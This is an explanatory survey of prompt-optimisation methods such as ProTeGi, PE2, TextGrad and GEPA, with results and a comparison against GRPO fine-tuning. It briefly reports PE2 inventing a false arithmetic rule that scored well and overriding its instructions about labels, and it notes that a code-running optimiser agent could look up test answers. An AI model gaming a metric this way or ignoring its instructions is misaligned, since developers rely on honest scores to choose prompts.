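The four tasks were yes-or-no classification problems: detecting jailbreaks, English hate speech, lies by politicians and sarcasm in Arabic tweets. For each task, Pryzant and colleagues sampled 50 examples for development and 150 for testing, and averaged the results of three trials. Professional machine-learning engineers had written the seed prompts in one quick pass, and every prompt included the same two randomly chosen demonstrations throughout the search.

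On average, ProTeGi's F1 score was 15.3% higher than the seed prompt's, 3.9% higher than that of a paraphrase search modelled on APE, and 8.2% higher than that of a method that adds, swaps, deletes and paraphrases phrases. The last method produced prompts such as "Hate speech following text?" The margins were similar across the range of budgets.

Going by these figures, the paraphrase search achieved about three quarters of ProTeGi's gain over the seed prompt without using any information about errors. The gain over the seed prompt may also be slightly overstated, because the reported score is the highest test score among the four final prompts. Picking the best of four on 150 examples raises the score somewhat by luck, an advantage the single seed prompt doesn't have.

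ProTeGi also beat AutoGPT, an open-source agent that manages its own feedback loop, by 15.2%. AutoGPT received the same number of examples and errors for six turns, but its final prompts for jailbreaks and sarcasm performed worse than the seed prompts. Criticism alone is apparently not enough to improve a prompt reliably, and ProTeGi's testing of many candidate prompts may account for much of the difference.

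Pryzant and colleagues repeated the comparison with the paraphrase search 12 times, with only six tests per candidate, to see how much the results varied between runs:

| Average accuracy over 12 trials | ProTeGi | Paraphrase search |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sarcasm | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Jailbreak | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Liar | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The standard errors were between 0.001 and 0.009, so ProTeGi's advantage was probably real on most of these tasks, but it was only 1 or 2 points on three of them. The gain was larger on jailbreaks, which was a new task at the time. The target model was less likely to know the task from its training, so a short seed prompt left more to explain.

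Beam search helped as well. With the same number of calls, it scored 0.85 on jailbreaks, against 0.82 for following only the best prompt and 0.80 for generating all candidates at once. On Liar, it scored 0.67 and both alternatives scored 0.63. On sarcasm, the differences were 1 to 3 points.

Performance on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds, which Pryzant and colleagues attribute to overfitting or to the search getting stuck. Stopping there would have cut the number of candidate prompts from 168 to 72.

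The model mattered more than most of these settings. Jailbreak detection scored 0.55 with the original GPT-3, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, 0.85 with GPT-3.5 and 0.88 with GPT-4. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a better critic from that of a better classifier.

### MAPO: feedback on successes, with a memory

ProTeGi generates its feedback afresh in every round, so feedback from one batch of errors can undo a change made in response to an earlier batch. Ordinary training has a similar problem, and the usual remedy is momentum. This combines each new gradient with a running average of past ones, so that random differences between batches partly cancel.

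Cui, Nandyalam and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to ProTeGi in *Momentum-Aided Natural Language Gradient Descent for Prompt Optimization*. Their method, MAPO, makes two changes. The optimiser model reads three examples that the target model got right, explains what the prompt did well, and revises the prompt to build on those strengths. It also receives a history containing one comment from each earlier round, chosen at random from those that led to the best prompts.

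With GPT-3.5, MAPO's best F1 score was higher than ProTeGi's on all three classification tasks: 0.98 to 0.965 on hate speech, 0.64 to 0.58 on Liar, and 0.66 to 0.635 on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With GPT-4o mini, a newer and better model, the two methods tied on two tasks and ProTeGi scored higher on Liar, 0.64 to 0.625.

MAPO's main reported result is that it reaches ProTeGi's best score in 77.9% less time, but this compares MAPO's time to reach that score with the length of ProTeGi's entire six-round run. If ProTeGi peaks after three rounds, as it did in the original tests, the saving is much smaller when both methods are timed to that score. With GPT-3.5, six full rounds of MAPO took longer than six of ProTeGi (871 seconds compared with 687 on hate speech).

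The separate tests of MAPO's two changes are more informative. Adding the history left the best score about the same, but the search reached ProTeGi's level in 285 seconds instead of 390 on Liar, and in 77 instead of 407 on hate speech. On Liar, the score was 0.66 with feedback on successes, 0.60 with feedback on errors, and 0.65 with both. These scores cast some doubt on the view that the search gets its direction from reading failures, though they come from a single task with 200 test examples.

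Cui and colleagues also could not reproduce ProTeGi's original result on Liar, even with its published code. They got 0.58 with GPT-3.5, whereas the original experiments mostly gave 0.64 to 0.67. The change of model may explain the gap, since they used a version of GPT-3.5 from October 2024 and the original work used one from January 2023.

Later attempts at momentum differ in what they remember. *DLPO* (2025) adds the last three rounds of feedback to the current one, and in its formula the weight shrinks with age:

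$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{final}} = \mathcal{G}_{\text{current}} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \gamma^{i}\, \mathcal{G}_{\text{past}_i}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number such as 0.9. Nobody can multiply a sentence by 0.9, however, and in practice the method does not specify $\gamma$ to the optimiser model. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, remember prompts instead of comments. Their method returns to earlier prompts that scored well, choosing them according to their accuracy on small validation batches, so the optimiser model's input doesn't get longer with every round.

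Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-MOP*, found that plain momentum did not help. On Liar and BIG-Bench Hard, a version of their method averaged 72.2% without momentum and 71.8% with it. The average rose to 75.4% when the program also grouped the comments by meaning and used the highest-weighted ones from each group. Their explanation is that comments from different errors often contradict each other, and a longer list of contradictory comments doesn't help the optimiser model.

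Batch size made a bigger difference. Raising it from 4 to 128 examples improved the score on Liar by more than 8 points, but larger batches didn't improve it further. Ding and Wang found a similar limit when they gave the optimiser model more examples, which they attribute to models using long inputs less well.

### PE2: better instructions for the critic

ProTeGi's requests to the optimiser model are only a few lines long. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, a group that included Pryzant, thought that this was too little guidance for a task that requires careful reasoning. Their method, PE2, adds three things to the request:

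- an explanation at the start that the work has two steps, first inspecting the prompt and the examples and then writing a better prompt
- a description of where the prompt will appear, for example before the question or after it
- a list of questions to answer for each example, such as whether the prompt describes the task correctly and whether it needs editing

The search is otherwise similar to ProTeGi's, with three rounds and four surviving prompts. Unlike ProTeGi, it can go back to a prompt from an earlier round if the newer ones are worse.

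With GPT-4 as the optimiser and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the target, PE2 scored 92.3% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. ProTeGi and an iterated version of APE both scored 88.5%, and the prompt "Let's think step by step" scored 86.0%. On GSM8K, PE2 scored 64.0%, ProTeGi 63.1% and "Let's think step by step" 60.9%. PE2's lead over ProTeGi there was about 12 questions out of 1,319, which could be due to chance.

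PE2 did best on tasks that contradict what a model has learned, such as arithmetic in base 8 or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. It beat ProTeGi on 11 of 12 such tasks, by an average of 6.9%, when both methods had to work out the first instruction from examples. It also improved a prompt of more than 5,000 tokens that experienced engineers had written for a company's system that sorts user requests, raising the F1 score by 8.0%. This is a stronger test than the others because the starting prompt was already carefully written.

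Ye and colleagues removed the three additions one at a time. Without the list of questions, development accuracy fell from 92% to 87% on MultiArith and from 68% to 61% on GSM8K. Without the description of where the prompt appears, accuracy fell to 63% on GSM8K but was 93% on MultiArith. They also tried to express two ideas from ordinary training in words. For step size, they limited how many words the optimiser could change, and for momentum, they listed past prompts with their scores. The results were inconsistent, and the final method uses neither.

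A better critic can still mislead the target model. Given only examples of addition in base 8, PE2 produced a false rule: add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both are below 50 and 22 otherwise. This gives the right answer for 5 + 6, which is 13 in base 8, but it gives 5 for 1 + 2. Prompts containing such rules averaged 37% on the test, compared with 28% for an optimised prompt that specified base 8, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong rule. In other runs, PE2 stated that the labels were wrong although its instructions said they were correct, and when given a hint that the numbers might be in another base, it chose base 80.

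*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall benefit from this kind of optimisation. It tested a reimplementation of PE2, whose original code was not public, on six tasks with GPT-4o mini as both target and optimiser. The optimised prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, depending on how many examples were available for the search, and the plain prompt averaged 74.5%. Putting 200 demonstrations in the prompt gave 77.8%, and retrieving five similar examples for each question gave up to 78.3%. The optimised prompt was ahead on one task, questions about social situations, where it beat the plain prompt by 1.5 points, or 3 questions out of 200.

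Using a small model as its own critic may explain part of this. Yan and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025. With the same model as the critic, the F1 score on Liar rose from 40.9% to 58.2%. When the critic was a version of the model trained to reason at length, the score reached 64.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 83.5% with the first critic and to 86.2% with the second.

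They also reran ProTeGi on the same target model with the reasoning version as the critic. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 80.7% to 95.1% and the Liar score to 58.5%. BIG-Bench Hard accuracy rose by only 1 point, which is within the variation between runs. Four other optimisation methods, including their own, also reached at least 93% on GSM8K, so the default prompt probably had a simple fault that almost any search would have fixed.

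## Written feedback in systems with several steps: TextGrad and GEPA

ProTeGi and the methods that grew out of it revise one prompt, so every wrong answer is evidence about that prompt. But many applications call a model several times for each request, with a different prompt each time. For example, a system that answers questions from an encyclopedia might use two prompts. The first tells the model to write a search query, and the second tells it to answer from the passages the search engine returns. A user asks how many people live in the archipelago that a certain parish belongs to, and the system replies with the population of the parish.

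The score is 0 whichever step failed. The query may have named only the parish, in which case the search engine never returned the right page. Or the passages may have contained both figures and the model picked the wrong one. Rewriting the answer prompt can't repair a bad query, and it could make the answers worse if the new prompt leads the model to guess a figure that the passages don't contain.

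MIPRO tries combinations of instructions and uses statistics to find the good ones, without identifying which step caused a failure. TextGrad and GEPA have a language model read the intermediate texts and work out the cause.

### TextGrad: passing comments backwards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, copied the structure of back-propagation. They treat the system as a graph in which every text is a node, including the prompts, the query, the passages and the answer. An arrow runs from each text to any text that a later step produces from it. For the parish question, one round goes like this:

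1. The program runs the system and saves every text.
2. An evaluator comments on the answer, for example that it gives the figure for the parish and not for the archipelago. The evaluator can be a language model, a set of software tests or a simulator.
3. The program sends the optimiser model the answer prompt, the answer and the comment, and asks how to improve the prompt. It does the same for the passages, and the reply might be that they should include a page about the archipelago.
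4. From the comment on the passages, the optimiser model writes a comment on the query, and from that a comment on the query prompt.
5. The optimiser model receives each prompt with its comments and writes a new version.

If $v$ is a text, $w$ is a text made from it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the evaluation, the comments on $v$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w} \nabla\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right),$$

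where $\nabla$ is a call to the optimiser model. It reads the text, what came out of it and the criticism of what came out. The union sign means that the program simply lists the comments. If the system uses a prompt in two places, or on three questions in a batch, the prompt collects comments from all of them. Real back-propagation multiplies and adds derivatives, so a weight that hardly affected the result gets a small gradient. Nothing here makes a comment on a blameless prompt small.

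The number of calls grows with the number of arrows. The example needs up to five calls per question to write the comments, and then two to edit the prompts.

A search engine has no prompt to edit, but comments on its results still have to reach the earlier steps. When a text has only one input, *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025) passes the comment on the text back to that input unchanged. When it has several, a model call works out what the comment means for each one. Retrieved passages depend only on the query, so a comment on them would go straight to the query without a model call.

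### Better prompts and better single answers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues optimised prompts for GPT-3.5, with the stronger GPT-4o writing the comments. Each search ran for 12 rounds of three examples, and the program kept a new prompt only if it did better on the validation set. They compared the result with DSPy, set to add eight demonstrations:

| Test accuracy (%) | Object counting | Word sorting | GSM8K |
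|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step prompt | 77.8 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| DSPy, eight demonstrations | 84.9 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| TextGrad, instructions only | 91.9 | 79.8 | 81.1 |

The counting and sorting tests had 100 questions each, so TextGrad's gain on sorting is about 3 questions, which could be chance. The gains on counting and arithmetic are more convincing, especially because the optimiser had seen at most 36 training examples. Combining DSPy's demonstrations with TextGrad's instruction gave 82.1% on GSM8K, only one percentage point more than either alone.

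All three systems had one prompt and one model call. The results therefore show that TextGrad is a reasonable alternative to DSPy for a single prompt, but the experiments didn't test its ability to pass comments from one step to another, which is the feature that distinguishes it from ProTeGi.

TextGrad's other well-known results come from revising the answer to a single question instead of a prompt. On GPQA, GPT-4o criticised and revised each answer three times, and a majority vote over the versions chose the final one. This raised accuracy from 51% to 55%. On LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, five rounds of revision solved 36%, compared with 23% for a single attempt and 31% for Reflexion, an earlier method of self-criticism. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also revised drug-like molecules using docking software, and radiotherapy plans using a dose calculator. A developer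 pays for these extra rounds on every question and doesn't get a better prompt from them. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

### When the comments blame the wrong step

In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested TextGrad on longer chains and found that comments often reach the wrong prompt. They describe three ways this happens, all of which could occur with the parish question. The comment can become too general on its way back to be useful for improving the query prompt. The error can be attributed to the answer prompt when the passages never contained the figure. Or the answer prompt can be at fault, and a muddled comment can lead to changes in a query prompt that was working.

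Huang and colleagues tested TextGrad on a chain of five parts using HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. TextGrad lowered the system's F1 score from 33.92 to 24.86. On their three other benchmarks, it stayed within 2 points of the unoptimised system. Agrawal and colleagues used a different pipeline on HotpotQA, and there TextGrad raised the score of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, from 38.00 to 62.33. TextGrad can therefore improve a long chain, but developers can't count on it to do so.

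Huang and colleagues' method, TextResNet, adds each step's output to a shared record, so that a later critic can still see what came before. A model then splits each comment into the faults a step introduced and those it inherited. If the fault is purely local, the program sends the earlier step a message that its output was fine. Huang and colleagues added the changes to TextGrad one at a time. The record raised the HotpotQA score to 32.15, splitting the comments raised it to 36.69, and blocking the part irrelevant to earlier steps raised it to 37.71. Finally, editing most often the prompts with the most comments about their own faults raised it to 46.23. DSPy with the MIPRO optimiser, which passes no comments back, scored 44.90. With 100 test questions, the difference between DSPy and the full TextResNet is too small to say which is better.

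### GEPA step by step

GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, gives up the idea of a separate comment for each part. Its name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and it keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a complete set of prompts for the system. The seed prompts are the first candidate. The program sets aside some of the training data as a validation set, scores the seed prompts on every example in it, and then repeats these steps:

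1. It picks a parent from the pool, using a rule explained below.
2. It picks one module, or step of the system, whose prompt it will edit. The modules take turns.
3. It runs the parent on a small batch of training examples, often three, and saves the full trace, which includes each module's input, reasoning and output and any results from tools.
4. The evaluator returns a score for each example and, where it can, a comment. For code this could be the compiler's error message, and for a search system a remark on each search.
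5. The optimiser model reads the module's prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt for that module.
6. The program runs the edited system on the same batch. If the average score has not risen, it discards the edit.
7. If the score has risen, the program runs the edited system on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

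The optimiser model does all the diagnosis in step 5, in a single call that includes the whole history of the failure. In step 2, GEPA picks modules in turn without any diagnosis, so it will sometimes edit a prompt that was not at fault. It relies on the tests to reject such edits.

GEPA's optimiser model can learn from the trace how a step usually fails, without being told. In a HotpotQA system that searches twice, the seed prompt for the second query said only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version explains that the first search used the original question and usually finds only one of the things that matter, so the model should look for the related page that is still missing instead of paraphrasing the question. Its example is a question about a whole region when the summary covers a single civil parish, for which it suggests searching for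 the population of the Madeira archipelago.

### Choosing the parent

Always editing the best candidate so far seems natural, but the search can get stuck if none of the edits to that candidate improves it. GEPA instead asks which candidates are best at something. Here are three candidates and three validation examples, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
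|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The program first lists the top scorers on each example: A and C on example 1, A on example 2, and B on example 3. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning the other scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A dominates C, so C drops out. A leads on two examples and B on one, and the program picks a parent with probability proportional to these counts, so A has a 2/3 chance and B has a 1/3 chance.

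B and C have the same average, but only B solves an example that A can't, example 3. If an edited version of B still solves example 3 and also solves the others, the search has found a prompt that edits to A might never have reached. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026) reconstructed a real GEPA search on competition mathematics in which the rule kept one candidate available as a parent despite its lower average.

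Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to edit by replacing it with simpler rules and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the seed prompts averaged 48.84. GEPA's rule raised this by 12.44 points, always editing the best candidate raised it by 6.05, and a beam of four candidates, as in ProTeGi, raised it by 5.11. About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depended on its rule, which uses the scores and none of the written feedback. The simpler rules did worst on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where both ended below the seed prompts.

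GEPA can also merge two candidates. If one line of descent has improved the query prompt and another the answer prompt, the merged candidate uses both improved prompts.

### GEPA against other prompt optimisers

The main comparison covers six tasks. Besides HotpotQA and IFBench, they are HoVer (checking claims against several documents), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing private details), AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math. The table gives the average score over all six:

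| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.40 | 66.36 |

Agrawal and colleagues summarise these results as a gain of 13% for GEPA against 5.6% for MIPROv2. Both figures are percentage points on GPT-4.1 mini, and GEPA's is for the version with merging. Without merging, GEPA gained 12.19 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 9.62 on Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 gained 2.61. Merging lowered Qwen3 8B's results, mainly on IFBench, where the score fell from 38.61 to 28.23. Agrawal and colleagues think GEPA merged candidates at the wrong time because they used the same settings for both models.

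Plain GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models, which is a stronger result than the averages. The gains varied widely. On GPT-4.1 mini, the HotpotQA score rose from 38 to 69, which accounted for more than 40% of the total gain, while IFBench, HoVer and LiveBench-Math each rose by 5 or 6 points. On AIME 2025, GEPA's 8-point lead over MIPROv2 is equivalent to between two and three of the 30 problems.

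GEPA writes only instructions, whereas MIPROv2 also searches for demonstrations, so GEPA's win conflicts with the finding by Wan and colleagues that demonstrations matter more. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change mostly to models becoming better at following instructions and examining their own mistakes. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes every later request cheaper. GEPA also learned from the evaluator's comments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions versus demonstrations.

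Like TextGrad, GEPA can optimise solutions to given problems instead of a prompt for future ones. Agrawal and colleagues gave it a set of programs to write for an AMD chip, using the same set for feedback and for validation. The programs GPT-4o wrote with up to ten rounds of correction used on average 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity. The best programs from the GEPA search averaged 30.52%, and a single prompt from the search reached 26.85%. GEPA had optimised that prompt on the same problems used to measure it, so the 26.85% doesn't show how well the prompt would do on new ones.

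### Where the rollouts go

GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. If the batch has three examples and the validation set has 300, testing an edit takes six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the edited system, and each edit that passes takes 300 more. If one edit in three passes, validation uses about 94% of the rollouts.

The Qwen3 8B searches averaged 3,936 rollouts per task. GEPA needed 79 to 737 rollouts to reach its best prompts, counting only those on training examples. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using a smaller validation set or a changing subset of the validation examples.

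Some validation is still needed, because passing the small test means very little. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 edits, from GEPA and several variants, that had beaten their parent prompts on three examples. On the full validation set, 233 of them beat the parent, 54 tied and 171 were worse. For GEPA's default settings alone, 85 of 150 beat the parent. The gain on the three examples had a correlation of only 0.076 with the gain on the full set.

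Their remedy, AdaGEPA, chooses the feedback examples more carefully so that fewer edits are wasted. It replaces at most one of the three examples with one that targets a known weakness of the parent, such as a type of request it often gets wrong. In the first experiments on six benchmarks, this raised validation scores by 0.7 to 3 points at the same budget. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on customer-service dialogues with ten pairs of searches, AdaGEPA was 1.6 points ahead at half the budget but level at the end, so it seems to find good prompts sooner without finding better ones.

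Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, separate writing prompts from validating them. Their program first builds a pool of 100 candidates. An edit enters the pool if it beats its parent on three training examples, and it can then become a parent without further testing. Once the pool is complete, the program runs 20 of the 100 on the validation set and returns the best. GEPA had 30 full validations in their comparison, so with 300 validation examples, their program would use 6,000 validation rollouts and GEPA 9,000.

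They tried two ways of choosing the 20. One picks them at random, and the other trains a small neural network to predict scores from the wording. The table gives average test scores over five benchmarks:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 19.41 | 41.38 |
| MIPROv2 | 22.57 | 40.86 |
| GEPA, 30 validations | 21.29 | 43.02 |
| Pool of 100, 20 at random | 21.96 | 45.15 |
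| Pool of 100, 20 by prediction | 22.80 | 45.68 |

Random choice beat GEPA in eight of the ten pairings of model and benchmark, and the two ways of choosing each beat the other in five. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the large and varied pool. The gains are small, and only the tests of the final prompts were repeated, not the searches, so a second search could change the ranking. The target model also wrote its own feedback, which probably limited all these methods.

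In a separate run, they gave each method 20 validations, and GEPA took longer to write and screen candidates than to validate them in eight of ten cases. For Llama on LiveBench-Math, writing and screening took 287 minutes and validation took 37. Rollouts on a validation set can run in parallel, but each GEPA edit has to wait for the result of the previous one. Fewer validations therefore save money, but to save much time a program has to write prompts in parallel, as Zhou and Cheng's does. Its total time was lower than GEPA's in eight of the ten cases.

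### Handing the search to an agent

GEPA's loop is fixed in advance, and the optimiser model only writes the edits. An agent, meaning a model that can run code and use tools over many turns, could decide what to test and when to stop. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a general-purpose assistant, takes an early step in this direction. Instead of running GEPA's software, it gives a coding agent GEPA's procedure as a request in plain English. The request is to split the data in half, keep a file of scores for each prompt, merge good prompts, and stop when nothing has changed for three iterations.

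Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, removed the fixed loop as well. Their system, ReASearch, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a few tools for improving a prompt. The agent can draw a batch of training examples of any size, run the target model on chosen examples and read the full traces, and run Python to analyse the results. It can also run a prompt on the validation set, but sees only the average score, so that it can't tailor the prompt to individual validation questions. It keeps a file of lessons about what worked and what didn't. On its last turn it picks a final prompt, or writes a new one, based on the whole search.

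Li and colleagues ran ReASearch and GEPA three times each, with the same agent model writing the edits and the same number of calls to the target model:

| Test score (%) | Target model | Seed prompt | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | 46.00 | 50.67 | 52.00 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.20 | 82.11 | 83.40 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 63.00 | 65.80 | 67.60 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 35.56 | 42.22 | 53.33 |

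A search cost less than $20 in API fees. On the first three tasks ReASearch led GEPA by less than 2 points, and on AIME the lead was less than half a problem. The lead was 11 points on Terminal-Bench, where the target model has to complete jobs on a computer's command line. Terminal-Bench traces are long and one failure can have many causes, so an agent that can analyse the logs with code probably helps more there than on school arithmetic.

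The agents also learned to do things that other methods have to build in. They retested promising prompts on more training examples before running validation, and returned to an earlier prompt when a series of edits failed. When there were few validation examples, the prompt they chose sometimes did better on the test than the one with the highest validation score, as one would expect if that score was partly luck.

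*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues for the same division of labour, in which developers fix the goal, the budget, the data the optimiser may see and the measure of success, and leave the rest to the model. The limit on data matters most when the optimiser is an agent that can run code, since it could otherwise look up the answers it is supposed to help another model find.

### Use in products

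The evidence on commercial use comes mainly from GEPA's *Showcase*, where the project collects success stories, so it doesn't cover companies that tried GEPA and gave up.

Google has built GEPA into two products for developers, its open-source Agent Development Kit, where a single command runs the optimiser, and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to the same page, several other companies use it to tune judges, which are prompts that tell a model how to rate something:

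- Dropbox tuned the judge that rates search results in its Dash product. The error against the reference ratings fell from 8.83 to 4.86 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, the share of replies in a broken format fell from 40% to under 3%. Adapting the judge to a new model now takes a day or two, where it used to take one to two weeks.
- Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, tuned the judges that rate its customer-support agents. Accuracy rose from 77.78% to 82.00% on one evaluation and from 68.88% to 88.89% on another.
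- Microsoft AI tuned a judge on about 2,000 human labels and used it to select training text for its MAI-Thinking-1 model.

LLM judges suit these methods well because the company already has human ratings to compare them with, which makes the metric clear. A cheap model with a tuned prompt can then rate far more items than people could. Databricks also reports that open models with optimised prompts did better than Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in its business agents, at about a ninetieth of the serving cost.

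## Does optimising a prompt match fine-tuning, and at what cost?

A company that tunes the prompt of an open model could train the model's weights instead. By 2021, prompt tuning matched fine-tuning on the largest T5 model, but it used trained vectors and whole labelled datasets, so the result didn't show whether prompts made of words could do the same. The main evidence on word prompts is a 2025 comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, who found that GEPA beat reinforcement learning on most of their tasks with far fewer rollouts.

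### The case for changing the weights

People who prefer fine-tuning argue that a prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned, whereas training can add knowledge and skill. Experiments by Petrov and colleagues support the claim about skill, since a prefix could not teach their model to count digits. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) makes a similar point about knowledge, noting that soft prompts typically don't adapt a transformer's feed-forward layers, where many researchers think the model stores facts. A written prompt can supply facts too, but only as many as fit, and the model has to process them again for every request.

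Fine-tuning can also use more data. Every training example contributes to a gradient, so a developer with 100,000 examples can train on all of them. GEPA's optimiser model typically reads three examples at a time and must condense what it learns into about a page of instructions.

A fine-tuned model also doesn't need a long prompt. LoRA's correction $BA$ has the same shape as the original weight matrix, so a developer can add it to the weights once and the model runs at its original speed. A server that handles many tasks with one model has to keep the corrections separate, which makes that speed a little harder to reach.

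LoRA loses little quality compared with full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two in 72 matched pairs of runs. Full fine-tuning improved the model more in every pair, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of that improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that full fine-tuning takes at least eight A100 processors and LoRA takes two. However, it recommends LoRA for a new style or format and full fine-tuning for a deep change in knowledge, so LoRA may not deliver the benefit that advocates of fine-tuning stress most.

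Many organisations can't do either alone. Most lack the processors and the expertise, according to *ALTO* (2026), which describes a system for running LoRA training jobs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell LoRA training as a service, but customers can only train the models these services support.

### How GRPO trains a model

Supervised fine-tuning needs correct outputs to imitate. In a system that writes search queries, usually nobody has written the ideal queries, but a program can check the final answer. Reinforcement learning can train a model from that score alone. The method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

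$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes six answers and two are right. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each right answer gets $+1.41$ and each wrong one gets $-0.71$. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

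If all six answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this advantage collapse in *P2O*. It does the most harm on hard questions, which the model has the most to learn from.

### GEPA against GRPO on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B for this comparison. GRPO trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 500 steps. At each step the system answered four questions twelve times each, for a total of $500 \times 48 = 24{,}000$ rollouts per task. GEPA left the weights unchanged and used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task.

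| Test score | Seed prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO was 5.94 points, which Agrawal and colleagues report as 6%. Its largest lead was 19 points, on HotpotQA, which they round up to 20%. GRPO won on AIME 2025 by 6 points, or fewer than two of the 30 problems. On LiveBench-Math the two methods were less than one question apart, so that task is a tie. GEPA's 2.7-point lead on IFBench, which has 294 test questions, could also be chance, but its leads on HotpotQA and HoVer are much too large for that.

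The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's search continued to 3,593 rollouts because a later prompt might have been better, so the full search used 6.7 times fewer than GRPO. Averaged over the six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. This slightly understates the saving, because GEPA's count includes validation runs and GRPO's doesn't. GRPO ran validation every 20 steps, which would add up to 7,500 rollouts on a task with 300 validation examples.

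GEPA's clearest wins came on systems that call the model several times, whereas both mathematics tasks use a single call. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the evaluator also gave GEPA a list of the documents the search still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. Agrawal and colleagues consider using such feedback the main advantage of learning in words, and a developer who has this feedback should use it. But because GEPA had more information per rollout, the comparison can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of changing the prompt instead of the weights.

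### Whether GRPO had a fair chance

GRPO hardly changed the scores on some tasks, gaining 1 point on HotpotQA and losing 1 on IFBench, which suggests that the training was too short or too cautious. The program accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update, so 500 steps would give only 25 weight updates. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO typically uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

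The training sets were small as well, with 150 examples each for HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench and 45 for AIME. GRPO therefore went through each AIME question about 44 times. GEPA is designed to draw general rules from a few failures, so it is better suited to small datasets.

To guard against a weak baseline, Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for GRPO's learning rate and two other settings. They also repeated the comparison on a simpler version of HoVer, letting GRPO change all the weights, and GEPA's lead was about as large. But that test used only one task, so the finding still depends on one small model and short training runs.

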